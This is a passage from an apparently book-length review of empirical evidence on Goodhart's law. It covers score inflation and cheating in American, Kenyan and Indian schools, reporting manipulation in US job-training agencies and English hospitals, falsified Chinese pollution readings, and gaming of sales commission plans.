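Kentucky's NAEP reading scores did rise later. Wise, who reanalyzed the results for the federal education statistics agency, gives averages of 211.6 in 1994 and 217.5 in 1998, a gain nearly three times its standard error. But the share of students excluded from the sample because of disabilities or limited English had grown from 3.9% to 8.9%. Hoff (1999) reported in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that after Wise used state-test results to adjust for the exclusions, the gain was as large as first announced. An audit after two years could therefore have missed a slow improvement in learning. Without a comparison state, though, we can't credit that improvement to the testing program.

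### How a score can rise without the learning

Koretz distinguishes two ways that teaching can inflate scores without cheating. In reallocation, teachers move time from the parts of a subject that the test neglects to the parts it emphasizes. Students may then know the tested topics, and the score misleads only because people take it as a measure of the whole subject. In coaching, teachers train students on incidental features of the questions, so students understand even the tested topics less well than their scores suggest.

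Coaching can exploit predictable questions, such as those on New York's seventh-grade mathematics test. One state standard asked students to compare numbers in scientific notation. Over four years the test included five questions on this standard, and four of them listed four numbers with the same base and asked for the largest. A teacher could tell students to pick the number with the largest exponent, and to break a tie by choosing the larger coefficient. Students who followed those steps would answer all four questions correctly without needing to know what an exponent is.

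Reallocation and coaching both depend on the test being predictable. Koretz cites an analysis showing that three years of New York's eighth-grade mathematics tests covered only 58% of the state's standards, while the Massachusetts tests covered 90%. He also cites evidence that students gained more on standards that had been heavily weighted in earlier years. That comes close to a real prediction about where effort will go, since anyone can work out the weights from past tests before seeing the new scores.

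### Chicago before and after the stakes

Chicago's schools had used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills for years with few consequences for low scores. In 1996–97 the district began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students met national norms in reading, and staff in those schools could lose their positions. Students in the third, sixth and eighth grades now had to reach a minimum score to move up a grade. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2002) could therefore compare scores on the same test under low and high stakes, using records that tracked individual students over time.

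By 2000, Chicago's mathematics scores were about 0.30 standard deviations above what earlier trends and students' characteristics predicted, and its reading scores were about 0.20 above. A comparison with other Midwestern cities gave slightly larger effects, of 0.35 and 0.25. The audit measure was a state test that the new policy did not reward. Chicago's scores on that test had been rising before the policy and rose no faster afterward. After Jacob adjusted for earlier trends, the policy's effect on the state test was slightly negative.

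The comparison has two weaknesses. Illinois replaced the state test in 1999, so the audit covers only the first two years of the policy, when gains on the Iowa test were still modest. The second is that teachers had treated the state test as the important one until the mid-1990s. If they then stopped preparing students for it, its scores could have stayed on trend even while general skills improved a little.

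Jacob therefore looked at individual questions on a form of the Iowa test that the district had used in 1994, 1996 and 1998. The share of correct answers rose 3.9 percentage points on basic mathematics skills, such as computation, but only 1.7 points on more complex ones. Computation with fractions improved 5.7 points, while multi-step word problems barely improved. The basic skills made up more of the Iowa test than of the state test, and they were probably easier to drill.

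Reading gains were similar across question types but larger toward the end of the test. After adjusting for question difficulty, Jacob found that students improved by 3.6 points on the first fifth of the questions and by 6.7 on the last fifth. He took this as a sign that they were persisting to the end. Random guessing could explain at most 10 to 15% of the total gains. Extra persistence is not cheating, and the higher scores may be a more accurate measure of what the students knew. But if students tried harder only on the test that counted, this would still create a gap between their scores on the two tests.

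Pressure also varied within Chicago, which allows a rough comparison. In 1998, grades in which students had to pass the test to move up gained 0.144 standard deviations in mathematics, compared with 0.067 in the fifth grade, where only the school was at risk. Low-scoring schools, which had the most to fear from probation, improved most on the Iowa test. Their state test scores showed no significant change, while scores in the highest-achieving schools fell by about 0.14 standard deviations in reading and 0.13 in mathematics. If stronger pressure did more damage, the low-scoring schools should have done worst on the state test. It is unclear why scores fell in the schools under the least threat.

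Other effects were easier to predict. Scores rose in all four subjects, but two to four times as much in mathematics and reading as in science and social studies, which carried no stakes. The share of students in special education rose from 11.6% to 13.9%, and placing a weak student there could keep that student's score out of the school's results.

### Cheating and generous grading

Some Chicago teachers changed their students' answers. To detect this, Jacob and Levitt's *Rotten Apples* (2003) looked for classes with both a jump in scores that disappeared the following year and a suspicious pattern of answers. Gains from altered answer sheets should disappear because the students haven't learned anything. Suspicious patterns included identical blocks of answers from many students, or weak students missing easy questions but getting hard ones right. Good teaching can also produce a jump,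 and classmates can make the same mistake, but the two signs should seldom appear together in an honest class.

Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that fairly minor changes in incentives strongly affected the rate. The figure is a minimum because the method would miss subtler help, such as a hint or a few extra minutes. In 2002 the district let them check the method by retesting more than a hundred classes under tighter supervision. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003) reports that scores in the most suspect classes fell by more than a grade level on average, while classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns mostly kept those gains.

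Cheating increased after the 1996 policy, but Jacob reports that the increase could explain only a very small part of the district's gains. That finding bears on *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a dissent by the testing researcher Richard Phelps, which blames score inflation on lax test security, whatever the stakes. Phelps is right that inflation doesn't require formal sanctions. Koretz describes an early experiment in a district without them where, four years after a change of test, third-grade mathematics scores were inflated by half a school year. But teachers there felt strong pressure to raise scores. Chicago's gains were also concentrated in particular skills, as one would expect from teaching, and better security would not stop teachers from spending more time on a topic such as fractions.

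In New York, teachers inflated scores when they graded the state's Regents examinations for high-school students, where 65 is usually the pass mark. Teachers used to grade papers at their own schools and had to regrade mathematics and science papers that fell just short. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie, Jacob and Rockoff (2019) studied the resulting bunching in New York City, where far too many scores were at or just above the pass mark and too few were just below it. They compared the actual counts with a smooth curve fitted to scores further away, and estimated that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the cutoffs.

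The state ended the regrading in 2011, which removed most of the bunching. The rest disappeared when the city moved to centralized grading, in which teachers no longer marked their own school's papers. The students and the examination changed little, which is strong evidence that the grading arrangements had made the manipulation possible. Pressure on schools seems to have mattered less, since Dee and his colleagues found little sign that accountability rules or performance pay drove the practice. They concluded that teachers mostly wanted to spare students the consequences of failing.

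An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10. Dee and his colleagues suggest that the extra points helped students who might have dropped out and hurt stronger students, who moved on without mastering the introductory material. Whether the inflation did harm depends on whether the goal is graduation or learning.

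### Students near the line

A pass mark can also affect which students get attention. If a school's rating depends on how many students reach a standard, the rating doesn't rise when the school improves a student who is already above the standard, or one who will stay below it despite extra help. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) tested this in *Left Behind by Design*, using Chicago's 1996 reforms and the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002 and required states to judge schools by proficiency rates. They compared students with similar earlier scores who took the tests before and after the rules changed.

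Scores rose for students in the middle of the distribution. The weakest students did not gain in either subject, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. Jacob had found a similar pattern in Chicago, where students who had earlier scored between the 10th and 50th percentiles gained more than classmates who had scored lower or higher. He also found that a student's own earlier scores mattered much less than the school's, which suggests that schools changed their teaching for everyone more than they targeted individual students.

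This can happen without score inflation. The students in the middle may have learned everything their scores indicated, and the whole average gain might also appear on a low-stakes test. The distortion would be in which students received the teaching, so an audit that reported only averages would not show it.

### Opposite results in Kenya and India

The American studies compare places or years that may differ for other reasons. Two randomized trials avoided that problem but reached nearly opposite conclusions.

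*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 rural primary schools in Kenya. Half, picked at random, entered a two-year competition in which teachers won prizes if their school's average scores on district examinations were high or much improved. The prizes were worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary. Schools lost points for students who missed the examinations, so they had no reason to keep weak students at home.

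More students took the exams, and by the second year students in program schools scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher than those in the comparison schools. They did no better on a separate exam that carried no reward. Teachers were absent as often as before and assigned no more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. The advantage on the rewarded exams did not last after the prizes ended.

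*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) studies 300 government-run rural primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. A hundred schools paid each teacher a bonus based on their own students' improvement, a hundred based the bonus on the school's average improvement, and a hundred paid no bonus. After two years, students in the bonus schools were ahead of those in the no-bonus schools by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, although neither subject affected teachers' pay.

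The size of the reward doesn't explain the contrast. The average Indian bonus was about 3% of annual pay, or a little over a third of a month's salary, which is within the range of the Kenyan prizes. The Indian teachers didn't turn up more often, either. They reported giving extra classes and practice tests, but the Kenyan teachers had also held extra sessions.

The tests are a more likely cause. The Kenyan program used existing government exams, whose format teachers knew. In India, an independent organization ran tests designed for the study, which mixed textbook-style questions with unfamiliar ones that required understanding. Students in the bonus schools improved on both kinds. Teachers can use extra practice sessions to drill technique when an exam is predictable, but they may have to teach the subject when it isn't. This fits Koretz's account of American tests.

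The payment rules differed as well. Teachers in India earned more for each additional point of average improvement above a low minimum, so most students' progress counted. Teachers in Kenya won prizes only if their school placed well against others, and they knew the program would last two years. Neither trial varied the type of test or the payment rule separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

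The Kenyan study also had a stricter audit, an unrewarded examination in the same subjects. The Indian study relied on unfamiliar questions within the rewarded tests and on two other subjects, where higher scores might partly reflect better reading. Its results are good evidence against narrow drilling, but they don't show that the whole gain in mathematics would have appeared on an unrewarded mathematics test.

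### State tests since 2009

According to Koretz, RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000) found a disparity like Kentucky's between scores on a state test and on NAEP, and studies of many states have found such disparities to be common, though not universal.

*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), the most recent large comparison of state test and NAEP scores, covers reading and mathematics in the fourth and eighth grades from 2009 to 2024. It includes only periods in which a state kept its test comparable, and its main analysis leaves out the pandemic years, leaving 628 pairs of two-year trends. On average, state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores over two years. Between 2022 and 2024, state scores rose by 0.050 standard deviations, while NAEP scores fell by 0.002.

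The gap is persistent but much smaller than in Kentucky, where reading scores diverged about fifteen times as far in two years. Earlier studies found an average gap of 0.08 across 26 states between 2003 and 2005, and about the same in four states in the 1990s. But there was no average gap from 2011 to 2013.

The steady average gap is hard to explain with a theory based on stakes. In 2015 Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with a law that gave states much more say over what happens to low-scoring schools, yet the gap has averaged 0.049 since then, compared with 0.045 for the whole period. Either the pressure that teachers feel did not fall with the federal sanctions, or something else sustains the gap. State tests may follow a state's curriculum more closely than NAEP does, as reardon and colleagues point out, so some of the extra gain could be real learning that NAEP doesn't measure.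 They report the gap without attributing it to inflation.

The gap reversed between 2019 and 2022, when state scores fell by 0.154 and NAEP scores by 0.126. The federal government suspended testing in 2020 and relaxed accountability in 2021, so state scores that test preparation had raised may have fallen further once the preparation stopped. But schools also closed during those years, and a single unusual period is weak evidence for this explanation.

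### Which predictions can these studies test?

The prediction that a proxy will improve more than its goal holds up well in these studies. Its success is somewhat more informative here than it was for best-of-n, where random error alone could produce a gap. Nobody selected the highest-scoring students in Kentucky, and random errors by individual students largely cancel out in a state's average. A gap as large as the one in reading therefore needs another explanation, such as coaching, a mismatch between the tests or a fault in their scaling. In India, the main exception, the audit evidence largely agreed with the rewarded scores.

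School studies are most useful for testing predictions about where effort will go. Someone who knew only the rules could have guessed that Chicago students would improve more in computation than in estimation, that science would lag behind reading, and that the students in the middle would benefit most. But the pattern of scores doesn't establish the motive. In New York, scores bunched at the pass mark even though school accountability seems not to have been the cause.

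It is harder to say whether learning then levels off or falls. On the audit measures, it mostly stayed flat or kept to its earlier trend, and Kentucky's reading scores later rose. The clearest harm was in New York, where inflated scores reduced advanced course-taking for some students but helped others graduate. These results are closer to Wang and colleagues' flat gold reward than to the collapses in some of the reward-model experiments, although an audit after two or three years could miss a slow decline.

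The share of a score gain that was false varied too much to treat as a constant. Almost none of Kentucky's early reading gain appeared on NAEP, whereas gains in India extended to subjects that earned no bonus. Koretz's account suggests that more of a gain will be false when the test is predictable, but nobody has used a test's predictability to forecast how much.

None of these studies measures learning across the full range of stakes, so none can locate a turning point. Most compare only two conditions, with and without the reward. Grade levels and schools in Chicago faced several degrees of pressure, but they also differed in student age and prior achievement, and their audit scores don't form an orderly curve. Measuring the full curve would require randomly assigning schools to several levels of stakes, from none to severe, and giving all their students the same unrewarded test for several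 years.

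## What happened when public agencies were given targets?

Most of the school studies compare the rise in a rewarded score with the rise in an audit measure. This comparison can reveal score inflation, but Goodhart's statement is about the link between an indicator and what it indicates. If every school inflated its scores by ten points, the scores would still show which schools taught best. The economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke devised a test of the link itself and tried it on American job-training agencies.

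### Does the link weaken?

Under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982, local agencies trained people who struggled to find work. Agencies received extra money if their trainees did well enough on measures such as the employment rate. The goal was to raise trainees' earnings above what they would have been without the program. A trainee who would have found a job anyway raised the employment rate without advancing that goal.

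Researchers usually can't see everything an agency does to raise its numbers, but the test in *A general test for distortions in performance measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008) works without that information. It requires a measure that began to earn agencies money on a known date, and a separate estimate of the goal. Researchers calculate how closely the measure followed the goal before that date and again afterward. If the association weakened and nothing else changed, agencies must have put some of their effort into raising the measure without a matching effect on the goal.

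An invented example shows why. Suppose training quality has a variance of 1 across agencies, and luck adds another 1 to the variance of their employment rates. Once agencies are paid for those rates, they also pad them, some much more than others, which adds a further 2. In the last row, padding takes up staff time, so each unit of padding lowers training quality by a quarter of a unit.

| Situation | Correlation of measure and goal | Slope of goal on measure | Covariance |
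|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reward, padding costs nothing | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Reward, padding harms training | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

With no reward, an agency one unit ahead on the measure is probably half a unit ahead in quality. In the last row, an agency with the same lead is probably only a fifth of a unit ahead. The covariance helps tell the two kinds of padding apart. *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Sloof and van Praag, 2014) explains that a lower correlation shows that the measure is distorted. A lower covariance also shows gaming, meaning effort that raises the measure at the expense of the goal, as long as incentives overall have not weakened. The test cannot detect padding if all agencies pad their figures by the same amount, because none of the numbers in the table would change.

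Courty and Marschke applied the test to one of the most important changes in JTPA's history, when the program began to reward agencies for trainees' employment and earnings measured three months after training instead of on the day the agency closed the trainee's file. They found evidence consistent with distortion, which Sloof and van Praag describe as weak support. This is the most direct test of Goodhart's law in a public agency, and its result is in the direction Goodhart expected but doesn't demonstrate a collapse.

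Sloof and van Praag ran the same test on companies that had begun to base executives' bonuses on Economic Value Added, a profit figure that subtracts a charge for capital. They concluded that the measure was distorted and that executives gamed it. Unlike Courty and Marschke, they had to account for the fact that the companies chose the measure themselves. A board may adopt a measure when it happens to follow the company's value unusually closely, and its association with that value would later weaken by chance. So they compared each company with a similar one that had not adopted the measure.

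A proxy can also be a poor guide from the start. In *When Do Regression-Adjusted Performance Measures Track Longer-Term Program Impacts?*, Schochet (2014) studied the centers of Job Corps, another American training program. Even after statistical adjustment, the centers' performance measures had no correlation with estimates of the centers' impacts. Goodhart's law assumes a statistical regularity that breaks down when it is used for control. If there was no regularity to begin with, rewarding the measure can waste effort but can't make the measure much less informative.

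### Choosing the day to count

An earlier study by Courty and Marschke, *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), documented one way that JTPA agencies raised their numbers. The rules let an agency wait up to 90 days after training ended to report whether a trainee had a job. Its best policy was to report trainees with jobs immediately and delay reporting the others until they found work or the 90 days ran out.

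Agencies behaved much as this reasoning predicts. In a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), Courty and Marschke estimate that the delays raised the employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%. None of those 11.3 points came from better training, so the capture index for that part of the rate is at least 1.

Near the end of the program year, agencies could also choose whether to report unemployed trainees that year or the next. Suppose the standard is 60%, and an agency has reported on 100 trainees and has 20 more who have finished training but have no job. If 75 of the 100 have jobs, the agency can report all 20 and still pass with 62.5%. If 66 have jobs, it can report only ten of the 20 before it falls to 60%, so it should hold the other ten until the next year. If 58 have jobs, it has already missed the standard and should report all 20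 now so that they don't count against it next year. Courty and Marschke also found this pattern late in the year, when agencies far above or far below their standard closed unemployed trainees' files sooner than agencies near it.

The manipulation seems to have harmed the training as well as distorted the figures. Courty and Marschke found that training raised earnings less at agencies that manipulated their reporting dates more, and less for people who trained in June, at the end of the program year, when agencies were more likely to cut training short. They infer that staff had diverted time from training to managing the numbers. The June result is better evidence than the comparison between agencies, because a badly run agency might both train people poorly and manipulate its figures.

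In the early 1990s officials moved the measurement date to three months after training. They also dropped a measure that rewarded low spending, because they believed it discouraged longer courses. Marschke found that the later date apparently encouraged training that raised long-term earnings, but that dropping the cost measure offset the benefit. Agencies then offered more classroom vocational training, which the cost measure had discouraged. It was the longest and most expensive of the main kinds of training and raised earnings the least. The later date also seems to have rewarded short-term help, such as transport allowances, that kept former trainees in work until the follow-up.

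The officials wanted to remove two distortions but appear to have also removed a useful incentive. To predict this result, a theory of where effort will go would have needed information about which courses worked, as well as which ones the measures favored.

### Hospitals under "targets and terror"

English hospitals faced much harsher consequences than JTPA agencies. From 2001 the government published an annual star rating for each organization in the National Health Service (NHS), based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which mattered most. Managers of poorly rated organizations risked public shaming and losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this regime "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet planning.

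The reported improvements were large. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but 5.3% did in the spring of 2004. Before the ratings, some ambulance services reached as few as 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. By 2003, the worst service reached nearly 70%. By March 2003, almost no patient on the waiting list for planned hospital admission in England had waited more than 12 months. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

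Bevan and Hood doubt that all of this was real. In a third of ambulance services, inspectors found that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. A graph of response times should slope down smoothly, but some services had a spike at eight minutes and too few calls just after it. Services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, putting from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls in that category. Some allegedly moved their depots from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people in time.

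Some hospitals brought in extra staff or cancelled operations during the period when the government measured emergency waits. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure they could see them within four hours, which tied up ambulances that other patients might have needed. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds, because patients were not supposed to spend more than 12 hours on a trolley before getting a bed.

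These methods differ in how much they undermine the figures. When a hospital hired extra staff for the week, the patients who saw a doctor quickly as a result did have short waits, though the next week's patients may not have. Changing a recorded time from eight and a half minutes to under eight helps nobody. But such changes affect only calls that were narrowly late, so they can't easily explain a rise from 40% to nearly 70%. Generous definitions of an emergency, or of when the clock started, might explain more of it.

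Patient surveys provide a rough audit measure for the emergency target. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in the department rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% two years later, which suggests that waits became shorter. The official figure for the later year was 96%, which was probably too high. Whether the official figures also overstated the improvement depends on the starting point. Measured from the 77% implied by the 2002 figure, the official gain is 19 points, more than twice the eight points that patients reported. But 139 of 158 hospital trusts, the organizations that run NHS hospitals, had officially reached 90% in 2002/03. Measured from 90%, the official gain is only about six points, less than patients reported.

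For planned care, Scotland is a better comparison than England's own past, because it had the same kind of health system but no such regime. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared how waits changed in the two countries, so that any trend common to both would cancel out. According to the summary in OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, they found that the policy lowered waiting times. The government gradually cut the maximum wait from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008.

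The comparison with Scotland can't show whether English records were falsified, so the audits that Bevan and Hood cite are useful evidence. One found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Another spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. These findings make the exact size of the English gain doubtful, but manipulation would have to have been far more common than the audits suggest to account for all of it.

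In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), Steven Kelman and John Friedman examined whether the four-hour emergency target led English hospitals to game the measure or shift effort away from unmeasured work. They found dramatic improvements in waiting times and no evidence of either side effect. A few hospitals could still have used the tricks Bevan and Hood list while the typical hospital simply became faster, so the two accounts conflict only if those tricks were common and harmful enough to affect the hospitals' overall results.

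### Bunching with a real gain behind it

Waiting times in English emergency departments bunched at four hours. In New York's exam scores, bunching was a sign that teachers had inflated the marks, but a hospital can produce it in two ways. Suppose ten patients would each have left after four and a half hours. Staff could record three hours and 55 minutes for all of them, or treat them sooner so that they really left then. The graph would be the same, but in the second case each patient would have spent 35 minutes less in the department.

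Bunching therefore shows that people responded to the threshold, but not whether the response was real. To find that out, researchers need an outcome that staff have no reason or ability to falsify, such as death. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) estimated what waits would have been without the four-hour target, using much the same method that Dee and his colleagues used in New York. They also looked at deaths.

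The study found that the target shortened visits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and that mortality fell by 14%. The target also led doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them to the hospital. Admission is expensive, and it gives doctors a way to end the waiting time that counts toward the target.

The extra admissions are a distortion, because the target changed medical decisions that it wasn't meant to change, but they might also have saved lives. To test whether the admissions or the shorter waits reduced deaths, Gruber and colleagues compared patients by how severely ill they were and hospitals by how crowded they were. They concluded that the shorter waits were probably responsible, though they called this evidence only "strongly suggestive". They judged the target cost-effective despite the additional care.

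The target produced bunching, changed doctors' decisions and encouraged some hospitals to leave patients in ambulances, yet patients seem to have been better off on average. This is difficult to explain with any theory that treats distortion and harm as the same thing. But Gruber and colleagues measured the effect of a target at only one level. A two-hour limit might have produced more admissions and fewer benefits, and their study doesn't show at what limit patients would have stopped benefiting.

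### When the record itself is false

When hospitals report shorter waits, outsiders struggle to tell how much of the improvement is real and how much is falsified. This is easier to estimate from China's air-pollution readings because the government changed who kept the record. City officials had reason to report clean air, since their superiors judged them partly by it. The national government then introduced automatic monitors, which made readings much harder to alter.

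Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu studied the change in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022). Cities automated on different days, so the economists could compare readings from shortly before and after each switch, in 654 separate comparisons. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher. Replacing the equipment would not itself make the air dirtier. If the new readings were accurate, the old ones had recorded about 74% of the true level (100 divided by 135).

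Some of the jump may come from differences between the old and new instruments, so 35% is probably an upper estimate of deliberate falsification. It is also an average and will not apply to every city. Still, few studies of organizations can quantify falsification.

The false readings misled the central government and also harmed the public. After automation, people searched online more for face masks and air filters, which suggests that many had not known how much protection they needed. This fits Campbell's view better than Goodhart's, because the harm went beyond the statistics.

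The jump doesn't show whether pollution targets had reduced pollution. If officials always reported 74% of the true level, a real fall of 10% would still have appeared as a fall of 10%. False readings create a false improvement only when they understate pollution by a growing proportion. The Chinese result measures an error in the level of the proxy, whereas the capture index compares gains.

### Which targets worked?

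Stronger pressure did not reliably do more damage. English managers could lose their jobs, while a JTPA agency risked only part of its budget, yet the English targets have the better record. The choice of measure seems to have mattered more. Waiting is bad for patients and can be dangerous in an emergency, so a hospital that actually shortens waits has done some good even if it improves nothing else. JTPA's measure, whether a trainee had a job on a date the agency picked, was much further from the goal of raising the trainee's earnings.

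Agencies that can choose their cases can also improve their figures by taking easier ones. Heckman and colleagues cite a study of published report cards on health care providers, which found that providers responded by treating patients who were less seriously ill. The study concluded that the report cards had left patients worse off overall. An emergency department has less freedom to choose its patients, though it can delay their entry. Choosing easier cases isn't always harmful. If the people who are easiest to place in jobs also benefit most from training, an agency that prefers them is serving the goal. To show harm, researchers have to establish that other applicants would have gained more.

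Measuring several things doesn't solve the problem if some are easier to measure than others. In a trial at Jobcentre Plus, the British employment service, teams could earn bonuses for meeting five targets. Heckman and colleagues report that the scheme affected the number of people placed in jobs but had little effect on the less precise measures of quality. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) suggests another explanation, that targets may work when people broadly agree that performance must improve. The English case fits, because long NHS waits had been a grievance for decades, but any popular target that happened to succeed would also fit. These explanations come from a handful of programs that differ in many ways and were not randomly assigned.

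Scandals make the record look worse than a fair sample would. Bevan and Hood acknowledge that the English evidence of gaming came largely from particular inquiries and anecdotes. Inquiries have no reason to examine honest, unremarkable trusts. The studies they cite found gaming in 7% to 33% of organizations. The lower figure comes from the spot checks, which found that three of 41 trusts had deliberately misreported. These percentages don't measure how much of the improvement was false, because a trust that altered a few records counts the same as one that altered thousands.

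But weak auditing can also hide gaming. Bevan and Hood point out that nobody systematically audited the English figures, and that the central government had little reason to look for problems in its own success. Of the nine trusts with improper waiting lists, five were discovered only after pressure from outsiders. So we can't simply assume that the scandals are exaggerated.

Researchers also introduce bias because they tend to study altered dates and false reports, which are easy to identify as responses to the rules. Heckman and colleagues note that these responses probably do less direct harm than the neglect of unmeasured work, which is much harder to detect. At one major English hospital, managers met a waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result. The waiting-time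 figures did not reflect this harm, which was discovered only because staff had filled in a clinical incident form for each patient.

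## What happened when firms tied pay to a measure?

Private companies mostly want profit, which is easier to measure than learning or health, so economists can sometimes estimate what it cost a firm when employees gamed a pay scheme. Economists also have the scheme's written rules. A commission plan states what a salesperson earns from each sale, so anyone can work out in advance who would gain from gaming it, and when.

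### A piece rate that worked

Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, paid its installers by the hour until January 1994. Over the next year and a half, it moved them to a piece rate that averaged about $20 per unit installed, and guaranteed them roughly $11 an hour if the piece rate came to less. Safelite wanted profit from sound work and used the number of units installed as a proxy. Most installers worked under both systems, so Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, could compare the same people before and after the change. His data cover 3,707 installers over 19 months.

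Output per installer rose by 36% overall and by 20% for a given individual. Part of the difference between these figures came from changes in staff, because the new scheme helped Safelite keep and attract fast workers. Average daily pay rose by less than 7%, so the labor cost of each unit fell by about a quarter. The published article, Lazear (2000), gives the rise in output as 44% and reports that profits rose too. The 36% figure is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to an ordinary increase of 43%.

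Installers on a piece rate have a reason to rush, but a badly fitted windshield usually breaks soon afterward, and Safelite knew who had installed it. The installer had to replace it unpaid and buy the new glass. Under another arrangement, Safelite gave the unpaid repair to a randomly chosen worker in the same shop, so colleagues put pressure on anyone who was careless. The 1996 paper has no separate measure of quality, so the evidence that piece rates did no hidden damage is indirect. Lazear also points out that the study covers one firm, where the case for piece rates was especially strong.

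### What the shape of a pay schedule predicts

Above the guarantee, Safelite paid about the same amount for each extra unit, but many sales plans work differently. In *The Cost of Comp Plans*, Kwak (2014) describes the usual plan in enterprise software, an industry he worked in, where a large system can take years to sell. Salespeople earn a low percentage of each sale until they reach a quota for the quarter or year, then a higher percentage, then a much higher one. Each jump in the rate is called an accelerator. Other plans pay a lump-sum bonus at a threshold.

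Suppose a salesperson could close a $300,000 deal either this quarter or next, and expects $400,000 of other sales next quarter. The table shows the extra pay from closing the deal this quarter instead of next under three invented plans. One pays a flat 7% of sales. Another pays 5%, plus a $20,000 bonus for selling $1 million in a quarter. The accelerating plan pays 5% on sales up to $1 million in a quarter and 10% on anything beyond that.

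| Sales so far this quarter | Flat 7% | Bonus at $1 million | Accelerator at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $800,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| $1,200,000 | $0 | $0 | $15,000 |

With a flat rate, the closing date doesn't affect the salesperson's commission. With the bonus, moving a deal is worthwhile only if it determines whether the salesperson reaches the threshold. Under the accelerator, the temptation is greatest for someone who has already passed the threshold. That person could offer the customer 10% off to sign now. The discount would cost the company $30,000 and the salesperson only $3,000 in commission, leaving the salesperson $12,000 better off than if the deal had closed next quarter.

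This kind of gaming arises because the plan pays different amounts for the same deal depending on its date, which matters little to the company. It can happen without a badly distorted measure of the kind the economist George Baker analyzed, since revenue is a fairly good guide to profit.

The salesperson must also be able to move the deal or change its price. Safelite's guarantee also created an accelerator, because an installer who was far below it earned nothing extra for one more windshield. Installers could in principle have gained by crowding their jobs into some weeks and working less in others, but drivers with broken windshields don't usually wait.

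### Deals and fiscal years

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading enterprise software company with an accelerating commission plan. The company wanted profitable sales and used the revenue each salesperson brought in during a period as a proxy. The incentive was steep, and according to Kwak, the top salespeople in this industry earn more than almost anyone but the chief executive.

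Larkin studied nearly 8,000 deals that 412 salespeople made over seven years, worth about $350,000 on average. For each deal, he calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later. He then estimated how much extra discount the salesperson had given to close it in the quarter that paid the most. The mispricing cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue.

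A reader of Kwak's article, who had 25 years in the industry, objected that executives chasing quarterly results are the main cause of such discounts, and that customers have learned to wait for them. That may explain why discounts are common at the end of a quarter, but it explains less well why they would vary with an individual salesperson's commission. Managers do have their own quotas to protect, though. Using data from 244 firms, the draft paper *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson, 2013) estimated that managers' interest in meeting those quotas explained 13% to 15% of the decisions to keep poor performers or adjust their quotas.

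The 6% to 8% loss includes only the effect of gaming and leaves out any benefits of the plan. Accelerating commissions may also have made salespeople work harder or attracted ambitious ones, and Larkin had no period with a flat commission for comparison. The company could have lost 7% of its revenue to gaming and still done better than it would have by paying only salaries.

Sixteen years earlier, *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (Oyer, 1998) had looked for similar behavior across manufacturing. The proxy was sales within the fiscal year, and the goal was again long-run profit. Beyond the usual seasonal variation, firms' sales were higher at the end of their fiscal years, and lower at the beginning, than in the middle. Prices also moved with the fiscal year. This is what one would expect if salespeople and executives were hurrying to meet annual targets, but Oyer inferred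 their incentives from the typical shape of their contracts. The bunching of sales doesn't by itself show how much profit the firms lost.

A jump in sales at the end of the fiscal year also has innocent explanations. A firm might end its fiscal year in its busiest season. *The Fourth Quarter Earnings Effect* (2025) addresses this concern for quarterly earnings. Or people may work harder as a deadline approaches. Steenburgh found in *Effort or Timing* (2008) that lump-sum bonuses mainly made salespeople work harder, contrary to the common view that they mainly encourage people to shift the dates of sales.

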